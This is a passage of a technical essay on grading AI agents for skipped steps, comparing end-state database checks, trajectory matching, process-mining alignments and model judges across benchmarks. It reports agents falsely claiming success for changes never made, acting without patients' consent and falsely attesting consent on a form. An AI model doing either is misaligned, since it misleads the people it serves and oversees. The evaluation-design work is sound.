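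The airline policy doesn't require the second look at the reservations. Sharma and colleagues tell their model to extract only rules that the source text states directly, but they also have it write a plan of the tool calls it expects for the customer's request, and the second look comes from that plan. Their count of omissions therefore depends partly on such expectations. They report 30 skipped verifications for Claude 3.5 Sonnet across 140 runs. A grader that enforced only written rules would not count any that came solely from a predicted plan.

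There is a good case for enforcing only written requirements. It is unfair to fail an agent for skipping a step that nobody told it to take. The benchmark's telecom policy tells the agent to check that a bill's status has changed to paid before telling the customer so. The benchmark has no similar instruction for airline cancellations. That omission looks deliberate, and even if it wasn't, a missing instruction can't count as a rule. Written rules also leave less room for the kind of disagreement that the ObligationBench engineers had over what was missing. And graders that add their own requirements are likely to demand unnecessary confirmations, which both companies want agents to avoid.

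The opposing argument is that people leave obvious steps out of their instructions. Nobody who asks for invoices to be restored from an encrypted backup adds "and delete the decrypted copy afterwards", but any competent engineer would delete it. A grader that checks only written rules would miss most omissions of this kind, including the most damaging ones. The developers' documents also support this view. OpenAI tells the assistant to consider "plausible implicit goals and preferences of stakeholders", and in *Our approach to the Model Spec* it says it expects agents to fill in missing details while carefully controlling side effects. Anthropic wants Claude to follow standards that users might never think to mention. For example, if Claude notices a second bug while fixing the first, it should point out the second bug, though not necessarily fix it.

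Both documents also limit how far an agent should go on its own initiative. OpenAI rules out pursuing goals that the instructions neither state nor logically imply, even helpful ones. An agent should protect the data it handles during a task, but it shouldn't reorganise the customer's other bookings because that seemed useful. An inferred duty is easier to defend when it concerns the agent's own actions and their consequences.

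By that standard, checking the booking again after cancelling it could qualify. Sharma and colleagues argue that tool calls can fail silently or return out-of-date results, so an agent that skips this check may report a success that never happened. The argument is strong when the agent has no other evidence. In the telecom case, the customer makes the payment on their own phone, and the agent won't know that it went through unless it checks. An airline agent makes the cancellation call itself and receives a result. If the result clearly confirms the cancellation, fetching the booking again adds little, and flagging the missing check is closer to a false alarm than to detecting a real omission. If the call times out or returns an unclear message, the agent has no basis for telling the customer that the booking is cancelled until it checks.

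The designer can write this distinction down as an obligation. The trigger is a cancellation call whose result doesn't confirm success, the action is fetching the booking again, and the deadline is before the agent tells the customer that the booking is cancelled. An agent that reports the uncertainty instead is excused from the check. Graders no longer have to infer the obligation once it is in the reference, but the agent might still have to if its instructions never mentioned the check. In that case, the designer can add the check to the instructions, or report failures on inferred obligations separately from breaches of the written policy so that a developer can see which rules the agent had been given.

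## Checking the end state

An end-state check saves the designer most of the work of writing obligations, because nobody has to define a trigger, a deadline and an excuse for each step. The designer works out what the database should contain after a correct run, and code can then score any number of runs the same way.

### How the comparison works

τ-bench and its successor τ²-bench score airline and retail tasks by nearly the same method. For the invented cancellation, it works as follows:

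1. The annotator's list of correct writes has one entry, a call to the cancellation function with the right booking number.
2. The agent serves a simulated customer, played by another language model, and works on its own copy of the database.
3. When the conversation ends, the grader takes a fresh copy of the original database and replays the listed writes on it.
4. The grader reduces each database to a hash, a short code computed from all its contents, and compares the two codes. A difference in any record gives a different code.
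5. The grader searches the agent's messages for any listed facts, such as "325".

The score is a product of two terms:

score = [final database = replayed database] × [every listed fact appears]

Each bracket is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. An agent that cancels the right booking but never mentions the refund scores 1 × 0 = 0. In this kind of scoring, called *gating*, one failed part fails the whole run.

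Exact comparison is fair only when every correct run leaves the database in the same state. Barres and colleagues explain that the original benchmark relies on carefully written instructions for the simulated customer to help ensure that there is only one solution.

τ²-bench has three further checks. A *status assertion* tests one condition in the final state, such as whether the customer's phone has service, and ignores the rest of the database. A *language assertion* is a statement about the conversation, for example "the agent diagnosed the cause of the issue". *Action matching* tests whether every call in the reference solution occurs somewhere in the run. Each task uses only some of the five checks, and a setting that Barres and colleagues call the reward basis determines which of them count. The telecom tasks use status assertions alone.

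The database comparison and the status assertions look only at the end state. The other checks read the run, and they find different omissions. In the airline task, the results would be:

| Omission | Database comparison | Search for facts | Action matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent says it cancelled the booking but never did | Found | Missed | Found |
| It never fetches the booking | Missed | Missed | Found if the solution includes lookups |
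| It never tells the customer the refund amount | Missed | Found if the list includes "325" | Missed |
| It never warns of the fee | Missed | Found if the list includes "75" and no other message contains it | Missed |
| It never asks for a yes | Missed | Missed | Missed |

A search for "75" doesn't check when the agent mentioned the fee, so an agent that cancels first and then writes "we have deducted the $75 fee" would pass. The search doesn't check meaning either, so "there is no $75 fee" would also pass. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) recommend that such searches handle negation and guard against agents that list every possible answer.

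Of the five checks, only a language assertion, such as "the customer agreed to the cancellation before the agent made it", could detect that the customer's agreement was missing. Such an assertion is a checklist item, and usually needs a model judge. *Benchmarking agents in collaborative real world scenarios*, from Sierra, the company behind both benchmarks, lists among its plans for future work rewards that depend on the interaction as well as on task completion.

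### Writes the agent claimed but never made

End-state checks are most useful when an agent reports a change it never made. If an agent wrongly tells a customer that it cancelled a booking, the customer may not find out until the airline refuses a refund. The comparison fails the run because the database still contains an active booking.

Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, examined 9,876 public τ²-bench runs by models from eight families. The benchmark had marked 1,730 of them as failures, and in 616 of those (36%) the agent's closing message claimed success. The share was 45% in airline tasks, 47% in retail and 3% in telecom. By model, it ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking.

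The figure of 616 measures false reports of success, and missing writes are one cause of them. Advani labelled the runs by searching the closing messages for phrases such as "successfully" or "all set", and human labels agreed with this method on 91.5% of a sample of 200 failures. An agent that changed the wrong flight and then reported success would also match.

The telecom share may be low because the customer in those tasks operates the phone and can see whether service has returned, which makes a false claim harder to sustain. Advani offers this only as a hypothesis, because the benchmark has one domain of this kind and it produced only 15 false successes.

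Model judges did badly at the same job. Advani gave five of them a mixture of runs and measured how well their ratings separated false successes from real ones. The measure, AUROC, is the chance that a judge rates a random false success as more doubtful than a random real success, so guessing gives 0.5. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best, scoring 0.64 when it read runs without their closing messages and 0.63 when it was given the full task specification. The judges tended to accept a confident closing message as evidence that the work was done. Some were older models, such as GPT-4o and o3-mini, so a current model might do better. The end-state check is perfect by definition in this comparison, because Advani took the correct answers from it, but the judges' low scores are still a good reason to query the database whenever a grader can.

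Sometimes the end state can't be checked, for example when a developer monitors live conversations without knowing what the correct end state is. Advani trained a simple text classifier for that situation. When it flagged the most suspicious 10% of runs, it found 72% of the false successes, compared with 13% for the best judge. However, half of the classifier's flags were wrong.

### Tasks where nothing should change

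The database comparison can make a useless agent look competent when a customer asks for something the policy forbids, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. A correct agent looks up the booking, finds that the request isn't allowed and explains why. It doesn't change the database, so the expected end state is the original database, which an agent that does nothing would also leave in place.

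Zhu and colleagues tested an agent that returns empty responses. It passed 38% of the airline tasks in τ-bench, while an agent based on GPT-4o passed 35%. The empty agent did not look up or explain anything, and on the tasks it passed, the end-state check detected none of the missing actions.

Agents that do some work can benefit in the same way. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues, 2026) describes a τ²-bench task in which a customer asks to return two orders. The agent transferred the customer to a human and never called the return function. The run passed because the expected end state was an unchanged database and no other check required the return, but expert reviewers judged it a failure.

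Test designers can prevent this when they build the task. For the telecom tasks, Barres and colleagues generate each problem from functions that break something, functions that repair it and functions that test the result. A task might begin by switching the phone to airplane mode. A program then confirms that the tests fail until the repair is complete and then pass, so an agent that does nothing can't solve the task.

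This approach doesn't work for a forbidden request, where leaving the database alone is correct. The designer needs to check for something else that a correct run leaves behind, such as a lookup of the booking or a message explaining the refusal. Running an agent that does nothing through the whole benchmark is an easy way to find the tasks that lack such a check.

### Violations behind a correct end state

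How often does a correct database conceal a bad run? Cao and colleagues ran three agents on τ-bench and had GPT-5 review each run with the policy and the task's answer key in view. The judge gave six yes-or-no verdicts, covering whether the agent:

- complied with the policy
- described the policy accurately
- did what it said it had done
- reported data accurately
- respected the customer's wishes
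- answered the customer's questions

Between 27% and 78% of the runs that the benchmark had marked as passing failed at least one of these tests. The researchers then read all 131 such runs from the airline tasks and confirmed the failure in 94% to 95% of them.

That range includes errors other than omissions. Many of the violations are false statements, such as an invented rule or a wrong price. In the airline runs, false statements made up about 35% of the errors for GPT-5, 65% for Kimi-K2-Thinking and 55% for Mistral-Large-3. The other categories mix omissions with different faults. Failing to comply with the policy, for instance, covers both skipping a required step and making a forbidden change.

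Cao and colleagues also counted the actions in the answer key that each agent failed to perform. Setting this count beside the violation rates, which follow from their success rates before and after the six tests, makes the difference clear:

| Agent | Passed runs with a violation (retail, airline) | Expected actions missing per run (retail, airline) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 27%, 27% | 0.23, 0.30 |
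| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 56%, 38% | 0.67, 0.70 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 76%, 78% | 0.23, 0.28 |

Mistral-Large-3 had by far the most violations but missed no more expected actions than GPT-5. Kimi-K2-Thinking missed more than twice as many as either. The count of missing actions also has limits. It covers failed runs as well as passed ones, and it includes only actions listed in the answer key, so it would leave out a skipped warning unless the key contained one.

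The simulated customer caused a few of the missing actions by agreeing to a change and ending the conversation in the same message, before the agent could act. Some of these runs passed by accident, even though the agent never made the approved change.

*BABA-Bench* (Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney, 2026) reports a figure closer to the share of skipped confirmations. It uses 47 simulated cases in health-care administration, based on the work of real patient advocates, who help patients get equipment, appointments and insurance cover. The agent contacts simulated clinics, insurers and suppliers. A program records what the patient has permitted and checks this record each time the agent acts.

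Fourteen models attempted every case three times, for a total of 1,974 runs. The agent reached all the required outcomes in 921 runs, but broke at least one rule in 254 of those (28%). In 164 runs, it lacked a permission it needed. In 126, it acted on or passed on something it had not properly confirmed, most often by acting before it had the necessary evidence. In 88, it did something that the case prohibited. A run can belong to more than one group.

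About 18% of the runs with a correct outcome therefore involved acting without a required permission. Across all 1,974 runs, 82% of the permission failures were failures to get the patient's consent. The most common was exchanging the patient's information without consent. The 18% is a reasonable first estimate of the share of runs passing an end-state check in which the agent should have asked permission but didn't, at least for similar work. All the cases come from one advocacy platform, and the harder ones raise the average. Agents broke a rule in 11% of the successful runs on the easiest cases and 45% on the hardest.

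The agents don't seem to have skipped permission to save effort. Successful runs that broke a rule took 80 steps on average, compared with 56 for those that broke none. A model that missed a permission in one attempt at a case usually missed it in another attempt too. Repeating a test and averaging the end-state scores would not reveal this kind of fault.

End-state scores can also mislead someone choosing between models. Claude Opus 5 reached the required outcomes in 81.6% of its runs and Grok 4.6 in 66.0%. When Vasudevan and colleagues counted only runs that broke no rule, both scored 52.5%.

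### Correct runs that fail

End-state checks also fail some good runs. Vaghasiya and colleagues had three experts review 112 runs by one model, Kimi-K2.6, on τ²-bench. The experts disagreed with the benchmark on 11 runs. It had failed eight they considered successful and passed three they considered failures, including the one where the agent never made the return.

One of the eight concerned a customer who wanted to cancel two flight reservations and asked what the other upcoming flights had cost. (The audit lists this task under retail.) The two remaining reservations cost $402 and $306, and the agent correctly answered $708. It also made all five expected calls and left the database in the correct state. But the run failed because the answer key required the characters "1628", a total that included reservations the customer was cancelling.

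Errors of this kind are common enough to affect comparisons between agents. Princeton HAL's *Benchmark* page lists known problems in 24 of the 50 airline tasks in the original τ-bench, including wrong answer keys and contradictory policies. τ³-bench, the latest release from Barres and colleagues, includes more than 75 task fixes.

Other false failures come from comparing too much. The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL) tests whether models call software functions correctly, and compares the state of a simulator with an expected state. Vaghasiya and colleagues disagreed with its verdict on 40 of 200 tasks. In a group of 50 tasks that they examined more closely, the benchmark failed 25 runs, 20 of them for a state mismatch. Some of these mismatches occurred because the agent had left out a required action, and others came from differences in punctuation or in fields unrelated to the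 request. The error label was the same in both cases, so a developer who counted every state mismatch as a missing action would overestimate the omission rate.

Vaghasiya and colleagues built a benchmark called Tool-Veritas to avoid these problems. After each turn of the conversation, code tests only the conditions that matter for the task, such as whether a calendar event exists. A model judge then assesses qualities that code can't test well, including whether the agent gave the user an adequate confirmation. The judge can't overturn a failure on a required condition, so a run with a missing write fails even if the agent's message is fluent.

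Across 70 tasks and six models, Tool-Veritas agreed with the experts on 401 of 420 runs. It failed the other 19, which the experts had passed, or about 5% of the 365 runs they considered successful. It passed none of the 55 runs they considered failures. These results come from the developers' own tasks, so they can't be compared directly with the τ²-bench figures.

They also provide little evidence about silent omissions, because the experts judged a run by whether it achieved the user's objective. Both the experts and the code could count a run as successful if the agent cancelled the right booking without asking. The high agreement supports using Tool-Veritas to check completed work, but a developer would need experts who looked for skipped warnings to know whether it finds them.

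The most troubling false failures for an omission grader occur when an agent is right to stop. In *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, Chung, Byun and colleagues (2026) asked web agents to complete tasks on simulated websites. One task was to book three guests into the cheapest Seattle condo with a pool. Fara, a small web agent from Microsoft, compared the listings, found the right property and reached the page with the "Confirm and pay" button. It ended the run there because it is trained to stop before entering personal or payment details. The standard end-state check scored the run as a failure because no booking existed.

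Chung and colleagues allow for this with a "Safe Pass" scoring rule, under which an agent succeeds if it has found the right item and gathered enough information to act, even if it never takes the final step. They also introduced the rule because some agents repeatedly failed to carry out the last action after finding the right item. The rule therefore passes agents that stopped for approval, but also agents that failed to finish, which is a real missing write.

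A simulated user can separate an agent that stops to ask for confirmation from one that stops without explanation. If the agent asks whether to pay, the user answers yes, and the end-state check then applies to what the agent does next. If the agent stops without asking or explaining, the run fails. The conversation has to stay open long enough for the user to reply. Some of the failed τ²-bench runs that Advani classed as honest failures ended on a question such as "shall I proceed?", so a low end-state score may partly reflect conversations that closed too early.

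### Leaving a record of the confirmation

The designer can make a skipped confirmation visible in the end state by adding an approvals table to the database. Each entry contains the booking, the fee shown to the customer and the time of approval. A status assertion can then test whether every cancelled booking has an approval that predates the cancellation, covers the fee and hasn't been withdrawn by the customer.

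The faulty airline run now fails because the booking is cancelled but the table is empty. The approvals should stay out of the exact database comparison, since their times will differ between correct runs and make every hash different.

This record is reliable only if the agent can't write it. In one case from Vasudevan and colleagues, a patient wants a mobility scooter and allows the agent to sign a form authorising contact with the primary care office. Claude Opus 5 ticked a box on the form stating that the patient had reviewed when the permission would end and how to withdraw it, though it had never raised either subject. It later booked an appointment with a wheelchair clinic, sent the clinic the patient's date of birth and member number, and cited a consent that covered only the primary care office. All 16 runs that reached the required outcomes in this case contained a false authorisation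 on that form.

A check that looked only for a completed form would have passed every false entry. The benchmark caught them because its program kept a separate record of what the patient had agreed to. In the airline case, the customer should create the approval, for instance by pressing a button on a screen that shows the booking, fee and refund. τ²-bench already gives simulated telecom customers their own functions and database, so a similar function for approving a cancellation would fit its design.

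An approval screen also warns the customer about the fee, because it shows the $75 before they press the button. But it can cause a false alarm when a customer accepts the fee in their opening message, because they have agreed without using the screen and the table has no entry. The designer can require the button anyway, which adds a step for the customer, or send runs with no entry to a model judge before failing them.

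Many other required steps are harder to convert into end-state checks. The system can log that the agent sent a warning, but someone still has to judge whether the customer could have understood it. And there is no obvious record to create for a clarifying question that the agent should have asked about an ambiguous request.

A stricter version makes the cancellation depend on the approval:

1. The agent requests a quote, and the system shows the customer the booking, the fee and the refund.
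2. If the customer approves, the system issues a token, a code valid for one cancellation on those terms.
3. The cancellation function runs only if the agent supplies a matching token.

If the fee rises after the approval, the token no longer matches. An agent that never asks for approval can't cancel the booking, so the booking stays active and the ordinary database comparison shows a missing write.

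This protects customers better than any grader, but it changes the agent being tested. The cancellation function's description now mentions a token, which is a strong hint that the agent has to ask first. If the agent misses the hint, the refused call is a reminder. A good score then reflects the model and the function together, and doesn't measure how often the model would ask if the function let it cancel freely.

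In the patient-advocacy cases, agents could read general guidance on when to get consent. Averaged over nine models, permission failures occurred in 29% of the runs in which agents read it and 39% of those in which they didn't. When Vasudevan and colleagues instead gave two models a verified sequence of steps for each case, the share of runs that reached every outcome without breaking a rule rose from 29.8% to 91.5% for one model and from 44.0% to 97.2% for the other. The sequence also helped the models find the right contacts and forms, so better handling of consent explains only part of the gain. Still, an agent that follows a procedure when its environment lists the steps may not follow it otherwise.

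A company should test the agent with the token requirement if it will deploy the agent that way. If the live cancellation function doesn't require a token, the test should leave the function unrestricted and record approvals where the agent can't see them. Vasudevan and colleagues' program similarly lets agents go ahead without permission and counts the breach against them afterwards.

A test with tokens can still provide some evidence about the agent's own habits. Tool-Veritas records first-attempt success separately from success after the agent corrects an error, and a designer can likewise record refused cancellations separately. An agent that calls the cancellation function before seeking approval has tried to cancel without it, even though the call failed. Only the first refusal in a run is informative, because the agent learns from it what the function requires.

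## Comparing a run with an expert's run

A customer's confirmation appears in the conversation even when it isn't recorded in the database. If an expert handles the airline cancellation and a designer saves the whole run, the saved run contains both the warning and the customer's yes, and a grader can look for them in later runs of the same task. Code can match a new run against the expert's step by step, or a model judge can read the two together.

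### Match modes

LangChain's *How to evaluate your agent with trajectory evaluations* defines four modes for comparing an agent's run with a reference run. *Strict* mode requires the same messages and tool calls in the same order. *Unordered* mode requires the same tool calls in any order. *Superset* mode requires at least the reference run's tool calls, and *subset* mode allows no tool calls beyond those in the reference run.

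The table applies all four modes to three runs of the airline task. The first is the faulty run. In the second, the agent does everything correctly and also looks up the baggage rules, which does no harm. In the third, it does everything except verify the customer's identity.

| Mode | No warning or yes | Correct, with an extra lookup | No identity check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | Fail | Fail | Fail |
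| Unordered | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Subset | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Superset | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Correct verdict | Fail | Pass | Fail |

No mode gets all three right. Superset mode is the natural choice for finding omissions because it ignores extra calls, but it also ignores messages. Subset mode is meant to catch unnecessary calls, and an agent that made no calls would pass.

Strict mode fails the faulty run only because the run has too few messages. Strict mode ignores wording, so the run would have passed if the agent had made small talk where the expert gave the warning and asked for approval. Strict mode would also fail a correct run in which the agent put the warning and the request for approval into one message.

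By default, LangChain's package treats two tool calls as equal only if their arguments are the same. Exact matching is right for a booking number. But suppose the cancellation function also takes a written reason, and the agent enters "customer request" where the expert entered "requested by customer". The grader would find no match for the expert's cancellation, even though the agent cancelled the booking. Designers can change this default.

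### Counting matched steps

Instead of a pass or fail, the grader can report how many steps match. *Step recall* is the share of the reference run's steps that appear in the new run, and *step precision* is the share of the new run's steps that appear in the reference run. (Step recall describes a single run, whereas a grader's recall is the share of real omissions it flags.) For the faulty airline run, the result depends on what counts as a step:

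| Steps compared | Step recall | Step precision |
|---|---|---|
| Tool calls only | 3/3 = 100% | 3/3 = 100% |
| All six events | 4/6 = 67% | 4/4 = 100% |

The warning and the yes are messages, so the grader can find them missing only if the designer has recorded them as events in the reference run. Tool calls come with names, but a person or, more often, a model has to label each message as a fee warning, a request for approval and so on. Labelling errors cause grading errors. The grader raises a false alarm if the model doesn't recognise an oddly worded warning, and it misses an omission if the model labels "some tickets carry a fee" as a fee warning.

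*AgentLTL* (2026) describes a framework that treats each tool call as a typed event. In one example, an agent that answers questions about code gives identical answers in two runs but makes no retrieval calls in one of them. Typed tool calls are enough to reveal that omission, whereas the airline example also needs typed messages.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing Before Acting*, combine step precision and step recall into an F1 score. They match only the names of tools, in order, so the faulty airline run would score 100%. With all six events, it would score

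F1 = 2 × 1 × 0.67 / (1 + 0.67) = 0.80

which looks respectable for an agent that cancelled a booking without asking. Longer runs dilute the omission further. An agent that misses two steps out of 30 has a step recall of 93%. A developer looking for omissions therefore needs the list of unmatched steps as well as the score.

### Missing tools in TRAJECT-Bench

*TRAJECT-Bench* (He, Dai and colleagues, 2025) compares models' runs with reference runs for 5,670 requests. It has 1,228 tools from ten areas, including travel and finance, and most reference runs use three to about ten tools. Requests whose tool calls don't depend on each other come in a simple version, which states what the user needs, and a hard version, which only implies it. For example, the user in a hard version might ask for hotels "with good record" instead of asking the agent to sort hotels by review score.

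*Exact match* is the share of requests for which the model chose exactly the reference tools. *Inclusion* is the proportion of the reference tools that it chose, which is step recall for tool names. Three of the ten models tested on these requests scored as follows:

| Model | Exact match, simple | Inclusion, simple | Exact match, hard | Inclusion, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-4 | 84.6% | 85.5% | 44.5% | 66.8% |
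| Gemini-2.5-pro | 85.1% | 85.4% | 44.2% | 65.2% |
| Claude-3.7 | 67.6% | 74.6% | 13.5% | 55.4% |

On the hard requests, Claude-4 left out about a third of the reference tools. The models tested date from 2025, and current ones would probably do better.

The two metrics together also show how much the inexact runs left out. Every exact match has full inclusion. On simple requests, the 15.4% of Claude-4's runs that weren't exact matches added only 0.9 percentage points to its inclusion score. If each request counts equally, those runs contained about 6% of the reference tools on average, so Claude-4 had usually missed nearly all of them. On hard requests, its inexact runs contained about 40%.

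He et al. attribute the gap between exact match and inclusion to models failing to find the complete set of tools. Extra calls can also widen this gap, and He et al. list redundant calls among the common failures. For example, a model asked about Zurich's airport also fetched the codes of every airport. Such calls don't affect inclusion, so it is the better measure of omissions. But if a model searches YouTube Music when the reference run uses Spotify, inclusion counts the substitution as an omission.

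To reduce this problem, He and colleagues removed tools with duplicate functions. A company may not be able to do the same with its own systems. If an agent can find a booking by customer number or by email address, a reference run that uses one method will cause false alarms on runs that use the other.

Many runs also reached the right answer with different tools. GPT5-mini answered 38.0% of the hard requests correctly but had an exact match on only 15.5%, so at least 22.5% had a correct answer without an exact match. In some of these runs, the model may have taken a valid alternative route. In others, it may have skipped a lookup and answered from memory, which would be a real omission if the user needed current information.

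### Aligning the two runs

Comparing runs position by position fails as soon as the agent does anything extra. If the agent in the faulty airline run also looks up the baggage rules after fetching the booking, only the first two events match the expert's run by position, and the cancellation and the refund message both appear wrong.

Process mining, the study of business processes through their event logs, has a better method. Analysts in this field check whether a log follows a prescribed process, which they call *conformance checking*. *Computational Complexity of Alignments* (2026) describes *alignment* as the state-of-the-art technique for this. An alignment pairs the steps of two sequences in order and leaves a gap wherever a step has no partner:

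| Expert's run | New run | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Verify identity | Verify identity | Match |
| Fetch booking | Fetch booking | Match |
| – | Look up baggage rules | Extra |
| Warn of fee | – | Skipped |
| Get a yes | – | Skipped |
| Cancel booking | Cancel booking | Match |
| State refund | State refund | Match |

Process miners usually align a log with a model that permits many sequences. An expert's run is the simplest case of such a model because it permits only one sequence.

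The same two runs have many possible alignments, including one that pairs nothing. As *Federated Conformance Checking* (2025) explains, the usual solution is to give each unpaired step a cost and choose the alignment with the lowest total. If every unpaired step costs 1, the alignment above costs 3, and pairing nothing would cost 11. *A Task Taxonomy for Conformance Checking* (2025) defines *fitness* as 1 minus the cost of the best alignment divided by the cost of the worst case, which here gives

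fitness = 1 − 3/11 = 0.73

The penalties need not be equal. If extra lookups carry no penalty, the baggage lookup no longer affects the score, and fitness is 1 − 2/6 = 0.67, the same as step recall. If we also set the penalty to 5 for skipping the warning or the yes and 1 for skipping any other step, fitness falls to 1 − 10/14 = 0.29. With these penalties, a run that skipped only the refund message would score 0.93. Extra writes should still be penalized, because an extra cancellation could do real damage.

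The alignment with the lowest total penalty can misidentify the error when a step happens too late. Suppose the expert gives the warning, gets a yes and then cancels, but the agent cancels first. If each unpaired step adds a penalty of 1, leaving the warning and the yes unpaired in both runs adds 4, while leaving the cancellation unpaired in both adds only 2. The algorithm therefore reports the cancellation as both skipped and extra, and treats the late warning and yes as correct. The run still loses marks, but a developer counting skipped confirmations would miss it. Setting the penalty for an unpaired cancellation higher than the combined penalty for an unpaired warning and yes makes the algorithm report the warning and yes as skipped instead. A precedence rule that requires both before the cancellation detects the error directly.

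An alignment is also only as reliable as the two records it compares. *In System Alignments we Trust! Explainable Alignments via Projections* (2025) notes that how to interpret an alignment depends on how much one trusts the log and the model. If the customer approved the cancellation on a screen that the log doesn't cover, the approval is missing from the log even though the agent did nothing wrong.

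### Showing the expert's run to a model judge

A model judge can recognise that "you'll get $325 of your $400 back" works as a fee warning, even if the message isn't labelled as one. The designer puts the agent's run and the expert's in the judge's prompt and explains how to use the expert's. Two recent prompts give nearly opposite instructions for using it.

Li and colleagues use GPT-4o as the judge and present the reference run to it "as a reference solution, not as the only valid solution". They instruct it to accept different tools or a different order of steps if these satisfy the request, and to penalise missing required steps. However, a run with "only minor omissions" scores 7 or 8 out of 10, and even incomplete runs that score 4 to 6 count as successes. The prompt includes only each run's tool calls, their results and the agent's final response, so in the airline example both runs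 would lack the expert's warning and the customer's yes.

In *SkillMentor*, Bao, Xie and colleagues (2026) tell their judge that the reference is "the CORRECT solution that should have been followed". The judge checks whether the agent followed the same logical sequence, completed every required subtask and avoided unnecessary steps. A perfect score requires a full match. This wording leaves the judge less room to excuse a skipped confirmation, but the judge may also mark down a harmless baggage lookup. Both groups wrote their prompts to score overall performance, so their results don't show which wording finds more omissions.

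The judge's instructions probably matter as much as the reference. In comparisons of written answers, *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) reports only modest gains from earlier prompts that included a reference but gave the judge little guidance on using it. The paper's own prompt has the judge decide which of two outputs is closer to the reference. This is poorly suited to detecting omissions, because a run that follows the expert almost word for word but lacks a required confirmation may be closer to the reference than a correct run that takes a different route.

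A more suitable prompt would have the judge list each expert step with no counterpart in the new run, then decide whether the task required it. Fox and colleagues found a similar benefit when judges of clinical notes listed the facts first and checked them one at a time.

### Anchoring on the reference

A judge *anchors* on a reference when it gives the reference too much weight. The judge might penalise harmless differences from the expert's run, or accept an omission because the expert made the same one. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) names anchoring on supplied reference material as the clearest failure it tested directly.

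*AgentJudgeBench* (Verma, Saha and colleagues, 2026) tests for anchoring in judges of planned tool calls. Each of its 3,808 tasks has a correct list of calls. Six judges scored plans written by five models, once with the correct list and once without it. A program also scored the plans against the list, and the paper measures how closely the judges agreed with the program.

Seeing the list improved agreement for QwQ-32B and GPT-OSS-120B but lowered it by 3.9 percentage points for Gemini-2.5-Pro and 1.5 for GPT-5.4. This is surprising, because the program calculates its scores from the same list. Verma and colleagues argue that the latter two judges followed the list's order too strictly and marked down harmless changes. But the program also marks down changes of order, so judges that did the same should often have agreed with it more.

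Their case studies show the opposite error. In 1,322 cases on hard tasks, Gemini-2.5-Pro scored the plan too generously when it could see the correct list. In one, a user asks for the growth rate of bacteria in cheese, a safe storage temperature and the shelf life at that temperature. The plan lacks the shelf-life call. With the list in view, the judge gave full marks for sequence and didn't mention the missing call. Without the list, it gave half marks, but it deducted them for a repeated call rather than the missing one.

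This case is weak evidence that the reference led the judge to miss the omission. The judge was scoring the order of the calls, and a separate score covered whether the plan met the whole request. Verma and colleagues had also told the judges to prefer full marks unless they found a clear structural violation.

The most informative test replaced the correct list with one from a different task. A judge that compared the plan with the list should have found many missing calls. Gemini-2.5-Pro's average agreement with the program stayed the same on medium and hard tasks and rose by 1.8 points on easy ones. Verma and colleagues conclude that the model anchors on a reference regardless of its content. The model may instead have largely ignored the list and reacted to other differences between the two prompts. Either way, a designer couldn't rely on such a judge to find steps that the expert took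 and the agent skipped. Designers can test their own judge the same way, by giving it an expert's run from an unrelated task. If its list of missing steps barely changes, the judge isn't comparing the agent's run with the expert's.

Verma and colleagues verified their lists in advance, so their study can't show whether judges repeat an expert's omissions. Matching by code does repeat them. If the airline expert forgot the fee warning, a new run without the warning matches perfectly, and a new run with it fails in strict mode because of the extra step. A judge that has been told the expert's run is correct may make the same errors, but including the written policy in the prompt at least gives it a second source.

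### Separating required steps from habit

A single expert run shows what the expert did but not which steps the task required. Suppose the airline expert always checks the customer's loyalty status before cancelling, though no rule requires it. If a new run lacks that check, aligning it with the expert's run shows a skipped step, just as it does for a missing warning.

Optional steps also caused disagreement in the study by Verma and colleagues. For 120 hard tasks, human reviewers checked the program's scores, which came from a single reference list per task. They agreed with 92.7% of the scores overall but only 85.0% on tasks whose reference lists included optional steps.

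The most direct solution is for the expert to mark each step as mandatory or optional, so that the grader can ignore missing optional steps. These marks apply only under the conditions of the original run, so the designer has to record the condition that triggers each step before reusing the run for other tickets.

A model can make a first attempt at the marking. *ExpRL* (2026) includes a prompt in which a judge extracts two to six checkpoints from a reference solution, then scores each step of another model's reasoning by whether it helps to establish one of them. This could work well for lookups and writes, but it is riskier for confirmations. Asking the customer to confirm gives them a chance to stop the cancellation but doesn't bring it any closer, so a model looking for steps that advance the task could easily leave that step out.

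Designers can also collect several expert runs and keep only the steps that all of them share. This removes the loyalty check as soon as one expert skips it. But if an expert forgets the fee warning in just one run, the warning disappears too. Suppose experts give the required warning in 95% of runs and check loyalty status in 80%, and that these choices are independent from run to run. The chance that each step survives is then:

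| Expert runs | Warning kept | Loyalty check kept |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 80% |
| 3 | 86% | 51% |
| 10 | 60% | 11% |

A looser rule that keeps every step appearing in at least nine of ten runs helps. It would preserve the warning 91% of the time, but also the loyalty check 38% of the time. No threshold removes a habit that all the experts learned in the same training course. Counting therefore works best as a way to shorten the list of steps an expert has to review.

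The steps that expert runs share also depend on the circumstances of those runs. If a customer has already accepted the fee in the opening message, the expert doesn't need to warn them about it or ask whether they accept it, and can cancel the booking right after fetching it. Adding this run to the set removes both the warning and the question from the shared steps.

Other ways of combining runs have the same weakness. Li and colleagues compare each new run with every successful reference run for the task and keep the best score, so an agent can take any known route. The faulty airline run would match the excused expert run perfectly. *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) turns successful runs into a compact state machine that records which steps directly followed which. If the excused run were included, the machine would link fetching directly to cancelling, and the faulty run would follow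 a permitted path.

These methods fail here because they compare only the agent's steps, and the reason the agent could skip the confirmation is in the customer's message. The designer can fix this by recording an event for what the confirmation was meant to achieve, such as "the customer accepts the $75 fee and the cancellation". This event appears before the cancellation in every correct run and never appears in the faulty one. It comes after the agent's question in most expert runs but at the start of the excused run, so the grader has to accept it at any point before the cancellation, which a single fixed sequence can't express.

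## Writing a checklist of required steps

A checklist can include steps that may happen at any time before a deadline and steps that only some runs need. Whether it reveals a missing step depends largely on how the designer words the items.

### What an item contains

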